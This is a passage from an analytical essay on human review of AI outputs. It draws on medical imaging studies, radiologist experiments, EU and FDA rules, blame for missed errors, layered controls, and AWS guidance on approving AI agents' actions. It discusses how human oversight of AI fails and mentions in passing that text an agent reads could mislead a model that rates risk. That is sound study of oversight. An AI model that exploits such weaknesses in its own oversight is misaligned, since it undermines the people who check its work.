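|---|---|---|
| All | 6.08 | 5.75 |
| 90% | 5.62 | 5.76 |
| 50% | 5.17 | 5.08 |
| 20% | 3.93 | 4.45 |

The method works, but people must still read many of the examinations. Handing half of them back to people reduces the average error on the rest by 15% for EchoNet and 12% for PanEcho. A hospital that wanted an average error of five points could let EchoNet answer 43% of examinations (95% confidence interval 26% to 89%) and PanEcho 35% (2% to 82%). Intervals that wide are not much use for planning. The figures also come from the best of four versions on a single hospital's patients, so another hospital should probably expect worse results.

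Passing on the riskiest tenth of scans did not help PanEcho, the better model. Kabra and colleagues suggest that a model trained on large and varied data makes more scattered errors, which are harder to predict from how a scan looks. They also warn that the method may miss sporadic errors, where the AI fails on one scan and succeeds on another that looks much the same. The contrast scans needed no prediction, because staff know whether they gave a patient a contrast agent. A hospital that knew about the gap in EchoNet's training could have banned the model from those scans. Kabra and colleagues could identify the gap only because EchoNet's training data are public.

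### The case for removing the reviewer

A reviewer can turn correct decisions into wrong ones. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 20 wrong. A reviewer catches 40% of the wrong ones, flags 5% of the correct ones, and reverses every decision they flag. The reviewer corrects 8 errors and creates 49, so the total rises from 20 to 61. With the catch rate H and the false alarm rate F, such a review reduces errors only if

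pH > (1 − p)F

For this reviewer, that means the AI would have to be wrong in more than 11% of cases. If a flag leads to a further test instead of a reversal, false alarms take time but don't add errors. If missed cases do more harm than false alarms, the review can be worth some extra errors. But as an AI improves, p falls, and a review step that used to help can start to do harm even though the reviewer is no less accurate.

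#### Radiologists with and without an AI

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, measured what 227 professional radiologists gained from an AI's predictions. The radiologists examined chest X-rays and estimated the probability of various conditions. They saw each X-ray with the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history (the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and lab results), both or neither. The researchers compared the answers with the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

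The AI was more accurate than 78% of the participating radiologists. Given one patient with a condition and one without, it assigned the higher probability to the patient who had it 85% of the time. When the radiologists could see the AI's estimates, their own moved 18% closer to them. Yet on average they became no more accurate, and they took 4% longer. The clinical history did reduce their average error, by 4%.

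Gains in some cases and losses in others cancelled out in the average. The AI helped when it was confident that a condition was absent, and did harm when it was uncertain. Uncertain predictions should not harm someone who uses evidence correctly, since they could always ignore an uninformative prediction. Agarwal and colleagues found two mistakes that together explain the pattern. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of the weight it deserved (0.26, where 1 is correct). They also treated its prediction as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

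An invented case shows how the second mistake does harm. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance at 50%, while the AI puts it at 30%. Both are judging the same shadow, so a sensible combined estimate lies between 30% and 50%. But a radiologist who treats the AI's 30% as separate evidence will raise the estimate, because 30% is three times the usual rate. If the radiologist gives the AI's figure full weight, the estimate rises to 79%. With a quarter of that weight, it rises to about 59%, so underweighting the AI limits the error here. The real radiologists also raised their estimates, on average, when the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, although they should have lowered them.

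Agarwal and colleagues then worked out who should decide each case. They used a version of the deferral rule that also allows a radiologist to decide with the AI's help. They valued the radiologist's time at $10 per patient and varied the cost of a missed diagnosis. For one common finding, the AI should decide almost everything alone if a miss costs less than $100. Even if a miss costs so much that the radiologist's time no longer matters, a radiologist should take part in only 51% of cases, and in most of those should not see the AI's prediction.

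This result is evidence against treating joint decisions as the safe compromise, but it depends on the radiologists' two mistakes. If they combined the evidence correctly, far more cases would go to a radiologist with AI help. Training in how to combine two readings of the same image might therefore help more than another warning that the AI can be wrong, though the experiment did not test such training. The AI was also an older one, first described in 2019, and answers were judged against the opinion of five experts because most of these conditions have no definitive test.

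#### Confident cases to the AI, doubtful ones to people

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) tested such a division of labour in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. Online participants judged whether factual statements were true or false and could search the web. GPT-4o, which had no web access, supplied a calibrated probability that each statement was true.

In a first stage, 1,501 people saw the AI's probability for every statement. This showed how often people were right at each level of AI confidence, which is all the deferral rule needs when people's time isn't counted. When the AI's probability was 50%, people were right 62% of the time, while the AI alone could do no better than a coin toss. When it was below 33% or above 69%, people did worse than the AI alone would have done, because they overruled it too often. They also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was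 certain than when it was undecided.

In the second stage, other participants worked under five different arrangements. The table adds the accuracy of the AI alone.

| Who decides | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| People without AI help | 68.9% |
| People who see the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| People who see one of three levels, like a traffic light | 72.5% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without AI help | 74.7% |
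| AI when confident, otherwise people who see its probability | 74.9% |

Dividing the statements between the AI and people worked better than either using the AI alone or having people review all of its assessments. It also more than halved the human work, from about 45 seconds per statement to 20. Almost all of the benefit came from giving people and the AI different cases. Once the AI had handled the cases it was confident about, showing people its probability on the rest added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. Such gains are not guaranteed. The rules that Shi and colleagues tested for choosing between human and AI answers generally failed to beat the better source alone.

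The participants made a different mistake from the radiologists. They gave the AI's probabilities roughly the right weight but trusted their own judgement too much. Twenty-nine percent of the statements they called definitely false were true. Correcting this overconfidence would have raised their accuracy by an estimated 1.7 points. Correcting their underuse of the AI would have raised it by only 0.1, so a course that taught them to trust the AI more would have helped little.

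Someone who can't tell an AI's good answers from its bad ones will follow too many bad answers and overrule too many good ones. Both experiments are therefore consistent with the many others in which people followed wrong advice.

In an August 2026 revision, Agarwal and colleagues estimated what would change with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, if people responded to its probabilities as they had to GPT-4o's. With web search, Sol alone was right about 86.4% of the statements. If people saw its probabilities and made every decision themselves, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. The best division of decisions between Sol and people would still give people 13.9% of the statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, but would be only 0.4 points more accurate than Sol alone. People would therefore have to judge about 35 statements to prevent one error. Sol is probably more accurate than these figures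 suggest, because 12 of 20 supposed errors the researchers checked by hand came from wrong or ambiguous labels in the test.

### Medical AI without a clinician

The law professor Nicholson Price has argued for preparing medical AI to work without a reviewer. In *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, Price (2025) points to growing evidence that clinicians are poorly prepared to make sure an AI is safe and effective for each patient. In an interview with the University of Michigan Law School, Price adds that the right clinician is often not there. A tool that does an ophthalmologist's job but needs an ophthalmologist to check it is of no use to a clinic that has none.

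The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* explains that Price wants regulators to test how AI systems perform with minimal oversight by clinicians, including in places with little medical expertise. Once a system is in use, experts would audit random samples of its results. Where clinicians stay involved in the meantime, Price wants regulators and hospitals to give them a clear and limited role. The test is the most important part of the proposal, because testing an AI only with attentive specialists doesn't show how it will perform with a tired generalist or with no doctor at all.

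Some devices already work this way. IntuitionLabs describes LumineticsCore (formerly IDx-DR), which looks for diabetic eye disease, as the first autonomous AI diagnostic system. More recently, according to Blake (2026) in *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports*, Vara, which reads breast screening images, received European certification in September 2026 to report normal examinations in 32 countries without direct review by a radiologist. The certification covers only normal results, so it divides the work much as the deferral rule would, with the AI closing the cases it considers clear.

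Auditing such a device is hard because its errors are rare. Suppose a programme screens 100,000 women, of whom 500 have cancer. The AI reports 60,000 examinations as normal, and 25 of those women have a cancer it missed, so only one normal report in 2,400 is wrong. A radiologist who rereads 1,000 of them at random has about a two in three chance of finding no missed cancers. If an audit of n cases finds no errors, the true error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. A clean audit of 1,000 examinations is therefore compatible with as many as 180 missed cancers among the 60,000.

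A radiologist might overlook the same faint tumour as the AI. The programme would learn more by tracing every cancer diagnosed after a normal report back to the original images, but those diagnoses would come months or years later. Someone would also have to connect each diagnosis to the earlier report. Price (2026) writes in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* that errors by medical AI often go unnoticed, and that even obvious injuries are not always reported to the FDA.

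### What a person can still add

People often know things that the AI does not. The radiologists did better with the clinical history, which the AI had never received because privacy law and practical obstacles make such records hard to collect for training. Their estimates also contained information that the AI's did not. A perfect combination of their estimates and the AI's would have ranked a sick patient above a healthy one 88% of the time, compared with 85% for the AI alone.

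This is a good argument for involving people, but a weaker one for having them review the AI's answers, because the radiologists did not achieve that gain when they saw both. An organisation can instead give the AI the missing information, or give people the cases where that information matters most. Some context will never reach the AI, such as a fall at home that a patient mentions only when somebody asks. A decision that often depends on such details should stay with a person, even if the AI does better on the written record.

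Another objection is that good test results may not carry over to ordinary use. The Regulatory Review describes an algorithm that detected pneumonia well at the hospital where it was developed but failed at others, because it had learned to recognise features of the hospital instead of the disease. Evidence from real use is scarce. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of the 1,357 FDA-cleared devices to a registered prospective trial. Only three had a study that measured outcomes that matter to patients, such as death or hospital readmission.

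Keeping a human reviewer does not solve this problem if the reviewer can't see the errors. AuntMinnie's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* reports that the FDA, in rejecting arguments for exempting some radiology AI from review before sale, noted that a physician reading a screening mammogram cannot definitively tell a device's correct alarm from a false one without a biopsy. Hospitals would do better to test the AI on their own patients before letting it decide alone. But the clinics with the fewest specialists, which have the most to gain from autonomous AI, are also the least able to test it. Price therefore wants policymakers, charities and large medical centres to develop standards that smaller ones can use.

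The last objection would apply even to an AI that made fewer errors than any doctor. People may have a claim to a human decision about their health, job or freedom, and the law sometimes gives them one. According to a Bar-Ilan University page on a forthcoming article, *The Duty to Care*, patients are often anxious, confused or dependent on professional judgement, and care involves a relationship as well as information. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky also allow for a social preference that people make the final decisions. In their experiment, the best arrangement in which people decided everything was right 72.5% of the time, compared with 74.9% for the best arrangement overall. Someone might reasonably accept that lower accuracy for a parole decision but not for a scan.

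A reviewer who approves 400 outputs a shift does not meet this claim either, because the patient gets neither a considered human judgement nor anyone to talk to. Price distinguishes asking a clinician to double-check a result from asking one to explain it kindly to the patient. A hospital could let an AI report normal scans and have a doctor available to explain a result, listen to a patient who thinks it is wrong, and order another test. The doctor would need time with the patient and the authority to override the AI's answer, but would not have to reread every scan.

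## What does the law require, and who answers for errors no reviewer could see?

The law can limit an organisation's choice between a human reviewer and other controls. It may require human oversight, give people a right to a human decision, or regulate software more lightly if a professional can check its advice. European and American rules all require more than a nominal sign-off, but they contain little about errors that the reviewer had no way of seeing.

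### What the EU AI Act asks for

The AI Act divides responsibility for oversight between the company that supplies an AI system (the provider) and the organisation that uses it (the deployer). These duties apply only to high-risk systems, which include AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices, and AI for sensitive purposes such as hiring, education and credit scoring.

Article 14 deals with design. Under the current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, a provider must build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The system must enable those people to:

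- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for malfunctions
- stay aware of their own possible tendency to rely on it too much, which the article calls automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely

For systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this rule for police, border and asylum authorities. The two-person rule is the closest thing in the article to an independent check, but two people comparing the same pair of similar faces may well make the same mistake.

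The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". The deployer must also monitor the system. If it has reason to think the system is dangerous even when staff follow the instructions, it must stop using the system and inform the provider and the authorities.

Neither article applies yet. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties. For sensitive purposes such as hiring, the duties now begin on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For regulated products, they begin on 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that the duties were postponed because the technical standards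 and national bodies that companies need to comply were behind schedule.

The Omnibus also weakened a training duty that covers all AI systems. Article 4 used to require providers and deployers to do their best to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. They now have to take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the old and new texts. Lawmakers reasoned that a strict duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller firms in particular.

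The change matters most for tools that are not high-risk, because Article 4 may be the Act's only rule about the skills of the people who check their output. It will probably cause few additional missed errors, since general literacy courses have done little to help people tell wrong answers from right ones. For high-risk systems, Article 26 will still require reviewers to have the necessary competence and training.

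### Would training be enough?

Suppose a high-risk system makes errors that leave no sign in its output, and the deployer trains every reviewer well. The reviewers then have the training that Article 26 mentions, but it is hard to see how they have the necessary support if they lack the evidence to catch the errors. It is also hard to see how the provider has built a system that people can oversee effectively.

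Laux and Ruschemeier expect some providers to read the clause on automation bias as a duty to notify, which a paragraph in the manual would satisfy. They reject that reading because Article 14 makes effectiveness the legal standard. A provider that never finds out whether its warnings work can't claim to have met that standard.

A provider could reply that Article 14 requires only what is "appropriate and proportionate", and that oversight is meant to "prevent or minimise" risks, not necessarily to remove them. That defence is fair if reviewers catch a useful share of the errors, but weak if they catch almost none. No court has yet had to decide how many they must catch. The Act also doesn't say what should happen when effective oversight is impossible, which Gaube and colleagues list as an open question. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*,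 adds that more accurate systems are harder to supervise, and that Article 14 does not address this.

The clause on automation bias also puts the duty on the provider, who has less control than the deployer over some of the causes. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the provider controls the interface and the instructions, while the deployer controls the workload and the working conditions. They argue that deployers should share the duty as far as they control the causes. In the earlier queue of 400 outputs, for example, an on-screen warning from the provider would still leave the reviewer 72 seconds for each output.

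The clause could even have a harmful side effect. To show that it takes automation bias seriously, a provider might make its system present its output as less certain, which would lead reviewers to overrule it more often. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that the deployer and the people affected would bear the consequences of the resulting mistakes. In signal detection terms, such a design shifts the reviewer's threshold for overruling the system but may not improve their ability to tell correct outputs from wrong ones.

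Breaches will be hard to prove. One wrong decision rarely shows that a reviewer deferred to the machine, and repeating the review as an experiment would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who might search the records for implausibly quick approvals. Measuring how many seeded errors reviewers catch would give more direct evidence.

Sometimes the parties won't agree on what an error is. In one of Laux and Ruschemeier's examples, a provider of hiring software treats a result as unfair if women's chance of an interview is less than 80% of men's. The software invites three of ten women and four of ten men, a ratio of 75%. The reviewer should object by the provider's standard, but the employer may still judge the process fair. EU discrimination law, which relies more on context than on fixed ratios, could support either view.

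### When does a signature count as a human decision?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to the use of personal data, whether or not a system is high-risk. Article 22 gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them (quoted in van Kolfschooten, 2024, *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right*). It allows exceptions for contracts, consent, and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards.

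In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union made it much harder for organisations to avoid the GDPR's rules on "solely" automated decisions by having someone sign each one. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness for lenders. Laux and Ruschemeier describe the test as whether the automated result was decisive, even if the person responsible had the power to decide otherwise. They conclude that an organisation could meet the AI Act's oversight duties and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR.

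It remains unclear how much human involvement is enough, and an outsider can hardly prove how much there was. A reviewer's rate of agreement with the AI is weak evidence, because if the AI is wrong once in 200 outputs, a perfect reviewer accepts 99.5% of them and someone who never looks accepts 100%.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) offers a more useful test in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), though it says the paper is not a legal interpretation. It calls oversight meaningful if a person's active involvement improves the system's decisions rather than being a formality. Where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS wants organisations to presume the decision is automated and treat the system as if it were working alone.

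The paper gives the example of Poland, where from 2014 to 2019 an algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories that determined how much support they got. Advisers at the employment offices had the authority to change a category, but they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidelines, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes. Better training would have removed only one of those obstacles.

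Article 22 may also restrict the arrangement described earlier, in which the AI closes the clear cases and people handle the rest. Van Kolfschooten describes diagnostic tools that show a doctor only the borderline images. A patient whose image no doctor sees has a stronger argument that Article 22 applies than one whose doctor looks at every image, provided that a wrong "normal" result counts as a significant effect. The hospital would then need to rely on one of the article's exceptions. Patients have few other rights to rely on, because EU law contains no specific right to refuse automated medical decisions, and the AI Act's right to an explanation excludes medical devices.

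### What the FDA expects a clinician to review

In the United States, the possibility of human review helps determine whether the FDA regulates medical software. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some software that advises health professionals from the definition of a medical device. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the FDA's nonbinding guidance, explains how the agency interprets this exclusion.

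Software must meet four criteria to qualify. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces. It must work with medical information, and it must support a professional's judgement without replacing it. Finally, the professional must be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

This fourth criterion is close to a test of whether a failure of review would be structural. The FDA recommends that developers meet it by explaining what the software is for, which information it uses, and how they built and tested it. The output should also show gaps, such as missing patient data. The agency does not accept that software for critical, urgent decisions can meet the criterion, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to check the output.

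The FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules against some programs that estimate a patient's risk of future heart disease from routine data. If such a program instead predicts the risk for the next 24 hours, the rules apply. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency has not said when a decision counts as time-critical, so developers can't be sure whether the rules cover the cases in between.

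Software can also fail the criterion by not showing enough evidence for its recommendation. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reproduces another example from the guidance, in which a program suggests what to do after a patient's annual mammogram. The decision isn't urgent, and the doctor is trained to assess the underlying studies. But the doctor can't tell which parts of the patient's record the program used, whether its developers tested it on independent data, or what drove the recommendation. The FDA therefore treats the program as a device. More training for the doctor would not change that, because the software would still omit this information.

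If software fails the criterion, the FDA regulates it as a device rather than banning it, so the manufacturer has more to prove and less depends on each doctor. This is sensible when doctors can't do the checking, but it is only a partial solution. Lunde found that very few cleared devices have trials that measured patients' outcomes. A hospital may also still expect its doctors to catch the device's errors.

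Even when software meets the criterion, its errors may go unnoticed, because the criterion concerns what a clinician could review, and a busy clinician may never do so. The FDA says only that developers may need to test with users in some cases. Much of the information it asks for describes the software rather than the patient. In the experiment with factual questions, explanations of the AI's answers exposed fewer errors than sources did.

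### Who takes the blame?

When an error gets past a reviewer, the reviewer is often the easiest person to blame. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares the person closest to an automated system to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. That person takes the blame for the system's failure despite having had little control over it, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of Elish's cases is the 2009 Air France crash, in which the pilots suddenly had to take over from the autopilot. The EDPS quotes Elish's conclusion that jumping into an emergency at the last minute "is something humans do not do well".

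Sometimes the human reviewer does deserve blame, though. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. She could have seen the road, so the failure was partly hers. But investigators also found that Uber had done too little to make sure its drivers paid attention.

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) argues that medicine is shifting responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors. In its example, a doctor judges from an ultrasound that a lump in a patient's thyroid is a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Following the AI could lead to unnecessary and possibly harmful treatment. A doctor who overrules it has to document and justify the decision, reassure the patient, and may be liable for a delayed diagnosis if the AI turns out to be right. The doctor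 therefore has a reason to follow the AI whether or not it is correct, and a course on automation bias would not remove that reason.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and argued more broadly that people cannot do what the policies expect of them. Green also argued that the promise of a human check makes faulty algorithms look acceptable and helps agencies and suppliers avoid answering for them. Green would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and then get public approval before adopting it.

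The first claim is too sweeping, since practice with failures made the students in the spacecraft simulation much better at catching silent faults. But the demand for evidence in advance still makes sense, since nobody can tell without testing which reviewers do well.

The claim that a human check makes faulty systems look acceptable has some support. The EDPS warns that organisations may test a system less thoroughly if they expect people to catch its errors. It gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended unsafe or incorrect cancer treatments in some cases. Its suppliers had assumed that oncologists would notice, but many oncologists lacked the time, tools or understanding to challenge it.

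### The case for a named person

If no particular person is responsible for a decision, there may be nobody to answer for it. The hospital blames the manufacturer, the manufacturer cites its instructions for use, and a patient with a wrong diagnosis has nobody to ask for a correction. Naming a responsible person gives the patient someone to turn to and the regulator someone to question. Gaube and colleagues warn against giving people responsibility without the power to prevent harm, but they also insist that organisations assign oversight to specific people with clear tasks.

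Naming a responsible person probably does not help catch more errors. In the hiring experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, people reminded of their responsibility did not check more. Reviewers may also put their employer first. The EDPS describes a study of AI recommendations in hiring and lending, which the EU's Joint Research Centre conducted with 1,400 professionals. The professionals were no more inclined to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and tended to rank the company's interests above fairness.

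Whom the organisation names as responsible for errors matters a great deal. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, the government demanded money from welfare recipients based on automated comparisons of income records. Staff were supposed to review the notices, but many processed them without a proper check because management rewarded volume over accuracy. Putting an employee's name on each notice would probably have changed little, but the outcome might have been very different if the managers who set the targets had had to answer for wrong notices.

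Answering for a decision is also different from deserving blame for an error. A hospital can name a doctor who will explain a wrong result to the patient and have it corrected, without pretending that the doctor should have seen the mistake. Blame should depend on who could have prevented it:

| Why the reviewer missed the error | Who could have prevented the miss |
|---|---|
| The summary gave an absurd address, and the reviewer had time to read it | The reviewer, or the employer if nobody had explained that AI can invent details |
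| The word "null" was missing, and the reviewer had only the finished note | The employer if the test result was available, or the supplier if the software could not show it |
| The reviewer had 72 seconds for a six-minute check | The manager who set the workload |
| An update made the AI less accurate in a way that no single case revealed | The supplier, or whoever was supposed to monitor results |

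Gaube and colleagues divide oversight in a similar way. One person corrects individual outputs, another follows the system over many cases and can have it redesigned, and a compliance officer enforces the rules. Each then answers for something they can see and change. But each may also blame another, so the organisation has to put the division of duties in writing before anything goes wrong, and should itself answer to the patient for any error that none of the three roles covers.

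## How should an organisation choose and combine controls?

Workplace safety has a standard answer to the question of which control to try first. CDC's *Hierarchy of Controls*, a guide from the US public health agency, ranks five ways of dealing with a hazard such as a toxic solvent. The best is to eliminate it by changing the work so that nobody needs the solvent. Protective equipment comes last. The top three levels rank higher because they control the hazard "without significant human interaction". The ranking carries over to AI errors roughly like this:

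| Level | Workplace example | Counterpart for AI errors |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Stop using the solvent | Take the AI off a task or a type of case |
| Substitution | Use plant-based inks instead of solvent-based ones | Copy doses from the drug chart by a fixed rule instead of having a model summarise them |
| Engineering controls | Barriers, ventilation | Spending limits, blocked actions, automatic look-ups |
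| Administrative controls | Training, rest breaks, job rotation | Training, human review, workload limits |
| Personal protective equipment | Gloves, respirators | Telling patients that an AI wrote their letter and asking them to check it |

Human review is an administrative control, because it works only if someone does it properly every time. An employer who responds to missed errors by training the reviewers is using a second administrative control to support the first.

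Hospitals rely on such controls for other hazards too. Liberati, Peerally and Dixon-Woods (2017), in *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward*, classified 42 controls that teams in four NHS hospitals had planned against hazards such as late treatment of sepsis. Thirty-five were administrative, six were engineering controls, and one was a substitution.

Liberati and colleagues blame the ranking more than the hospitals. They argue that a control should fit the hazard. If staff do not know a procedure, training deals with the cause, and an engineering control may not. "Training" can also mean anything from a lecture to a group simulation, so a single rank for it makes little sense. The study did not measure whether any of the 42 controls reduced harm, so it can't show that the low-ranked ones worked. But the argument about fit agrees with the spacecraft experiment, where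 practice with silent faults helped students catch silent faults but did not help them catch false diagnoses. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* suggests asking why a course did not work last time before repeating it.

The comparison with solvents also fails at the top of the ranking. Removing a solvent ends the risk of breathing it in, but when an organisation takes the AI off a task, a person still has to do the work, and that person makes mistakes too. Taking the AI off a task is therefore a substitution, and CDC advises employers to compare the risks of a substitute with those of the original.

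Automatic checks also differ from physical barriers. A machine check may well miss the errors that are hardest to see, whereas a ventilation hood removes fumes whether or not people can smell them. A person also usually has to decide what to do about the outputs a check flags.

### Two hundred errors a month

Suppose an AI produces 10,000 outputs a month, and 200 contain serious errors. The organisation considers training its reviewers, adding a machine check before human review, and taking the AI off some cases.

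| Controls in place | Errors that get through |
|---|---|
| Reviewers who catch 40% | 120 |
| Trained reviewers who catch 50% | 100 |
| Machine check that catches 70%, then reviewers who catch 40% of the rest | 36 |
| The same check, then reviewers who catch only 20% of the rest | 48 |
| The same check and reviewers, with the AI taken off 2,000 cases | 44 |

The machine check leaves 60 errors for the reviewers. If they still caught 40% of them, 36 would get through. That assumes the check and the reviewers miss different errors. If the check has already removed the easy ones, the reviewers may catch only 20% of the rest, and 48 would get through. Even then, the check helps far more than the course.

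Adding the check also makes the course less valuable. Without the check, raising reviewers' catch rate by ten percentage points would catch 20 more errors. With it, going from 20% to 30% would catch only six more, and those are likely to be the errors that are hardest to teach people to see. Showing reviewers the source documents might do more. If that raised their catch rate on the remaining 60 errors to 60%, only 24 would get through.

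Now suppose that half of the AI's errors fall in 2,000 cases of an unusual type. The AI gets 5% of these wrong, while staff working without it get 1% wrong, so it seems clearly better to have staff handle these cases without it. The other 8,000 outputs contain 100 errors. The machine check reduces these to 30, and the reviewers then reduce them to 24. The staff make 20 errors in the unusual cases, which brings the total to 44.

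The restriction adds 2,000 cases of manual work and reduces total errors from 48 to 44. The AI made 100 errors in those cases, a rate of 5%, but the machine check and the reviewers were already stopping 76 of them. The restriction therefore replaces the 24 errors that got through with 20 made by staff. It reduces errors only if staff err on fewer than 1.2% of the cases, so their error rate should have been compared with 1.2% rather than 5%. If staff erred on 2% of the cases, the total would rise to 64.

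But the result depends on where the machine check fails. So far, the check has caught 70% of the errors in both groups of cases. If it caught only 50% in the unusual cases and 90% in the others, the total before the restriction would still be 48, but 40 of those errors would come from the unusual cases. Taking the AI off the unusual cases would then cut the total to 28. An organisation therefore needs to know, for each type of case, how many errors get past its existing controls and how often its own staff would be wrong. It needs the same human error rate to apply the deferral rule.

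### False alarms and delay

Counting only missed errors makes every extra control look good. Suppose the machine check also flags 5% of the 9,800 correct outputs. It then raises 630 flags a month, 140 of them correct. Resolving them at six minutes each takes 63 hours, or 27 minutes for each error caught.

The reviewers read the other 9,370 outputs. At six minutes each, this takes 937 hours, and they find 12 errors, or one every 78 hours. If they also flag 5% of the correct outputs, only about one in 40 of their flags will be right. If they then reverse every output they flag, they will introduce far more errors than they correct.

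Handling a case without the AI might take 15 minutes instead of the six a review takes. Taking the AI off 2,000 cases would then add 300 hours of work a month. That is 75 hours per error prevented if the restriction prevents four errors, or 15 hours if it prevents 20, as it would where the machine check is weak.

The course could also increase false alarms. If the reviewers started with a false alarm rate of 5% and the course only made them more suspicious, increasing the share of errors they catch from 40% to 50% would raise their false alarms from 490 to about 800.

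Flags also cause delay. With 21 working days in the month, the machine check raises 30 flags a day. If staff can settle only 25 a day, the backlog reaches 105 by the end of the month, and a new flag then waits about four days. Most of the waiting outputs are correct. A supplier can probably wait four days for a payment, but a patient may not be able to wait that long for a prescription.

### Patriot and AEGIS

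*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares two American missile defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's AEGIS, which show what can happen when an organisation relies more on the machine or more on the person. Both systems track aircraft and missiles by radar and can fire without human input unless a person stops them.

The US Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default for the Patriot missile system, because operators have very little time to decide about a ballistic missile. Critics faulted the training for drilling routines instead of judgement. In Iraq in 2003, Patriot was involved in three friendly-fire incidents. In two of them, it misidentified coalition aircraft, killing three people in total. In some of the incidents, the system was not in its fully automatic mode, and an operator had confirmed the wrong target.

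The Navy gives people more of the work. Several qualified sailors take part in identifying each radar contact, and a training manual warns them that the identification equipment may be faulty. Yet in 1988 the USS Vincennes, which carried AEGIS, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. AEGIS had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian ships at the time, reported a descending military aircraft.

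Kahn and colleagues conclude that people trained to be sceptical of a system can still misread it under extreme stress. Their evidence for the training is weaker than it looks, because the manual they quote dates from 1991, three years after the disaster. A few incidents can't show whether it is safer overall to give the person the final say or to trust the machine, but they do show that either policy exposes an organisation to the errors of whichever it relies on. A forced pause whenever the crew's report contradicted the system might have saved the airliner, but it would have delayed the response if the aircraft had been hostile.

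Retraining the Patriot operators would have fixed only part of the problem. A 2005 review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, also found fault with the system's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software.

### What Amazon uses alongside human approval

Amazon has come to doubt that people can keep approving an AI agent's actions carefully. In a 2026 interview reported by The Next Web, Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, compared approvers to nurses who respond to every alarm on their first day but miss a real emergency after weeks of false alarms. He said approvers do a good job at first, then an acceptable one, and soon a poor one.

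Amazon's cloud division, AWS, warns in *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* (April 2026) that when every action needs approval, approvals become "reflexive rather than deliberate" and liability shifts to people who were bound to fail. Shifting liability does not reduce harm, which is why *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) excludes risk transfer from its definition of mitigation.

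AWS recommends starting with fixed limits outside the agent. Ordinary software controls which tools the agent can use, which operations it can perform and which data it can reach, regardless of what the agent writes. People approve only actions with serious consequences, such as financial transactions or changes to valuable data. The organisation records what the agent recommended, what the person decided and what happened. If the record for a type of operation is good, the organisation can move it to review after the fact, and eventually to full autonomy. It can also reinstate approval later, and some limits are permanent.

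Only the outcomes in this record matter, because people who approve by reflex agree with the agent whether or not it is right.

AWS adds some practical details in its other guidance:

- AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* advises using fixed rules to decide which actions need approval, because misleading text that an agent has read could also fool a model that rates the risk. If nobody answers a request in time, the system should usually block the action.
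- AWS's *Balancing speed and safety*, on agents that write code, calls human review "a secondary control, not a guarantee". Automatic scans stop unsafe code first, and preferably a different model from the one that wrote the code reviews it. The guidance also warns against checks so irritating that teams find ways around them.

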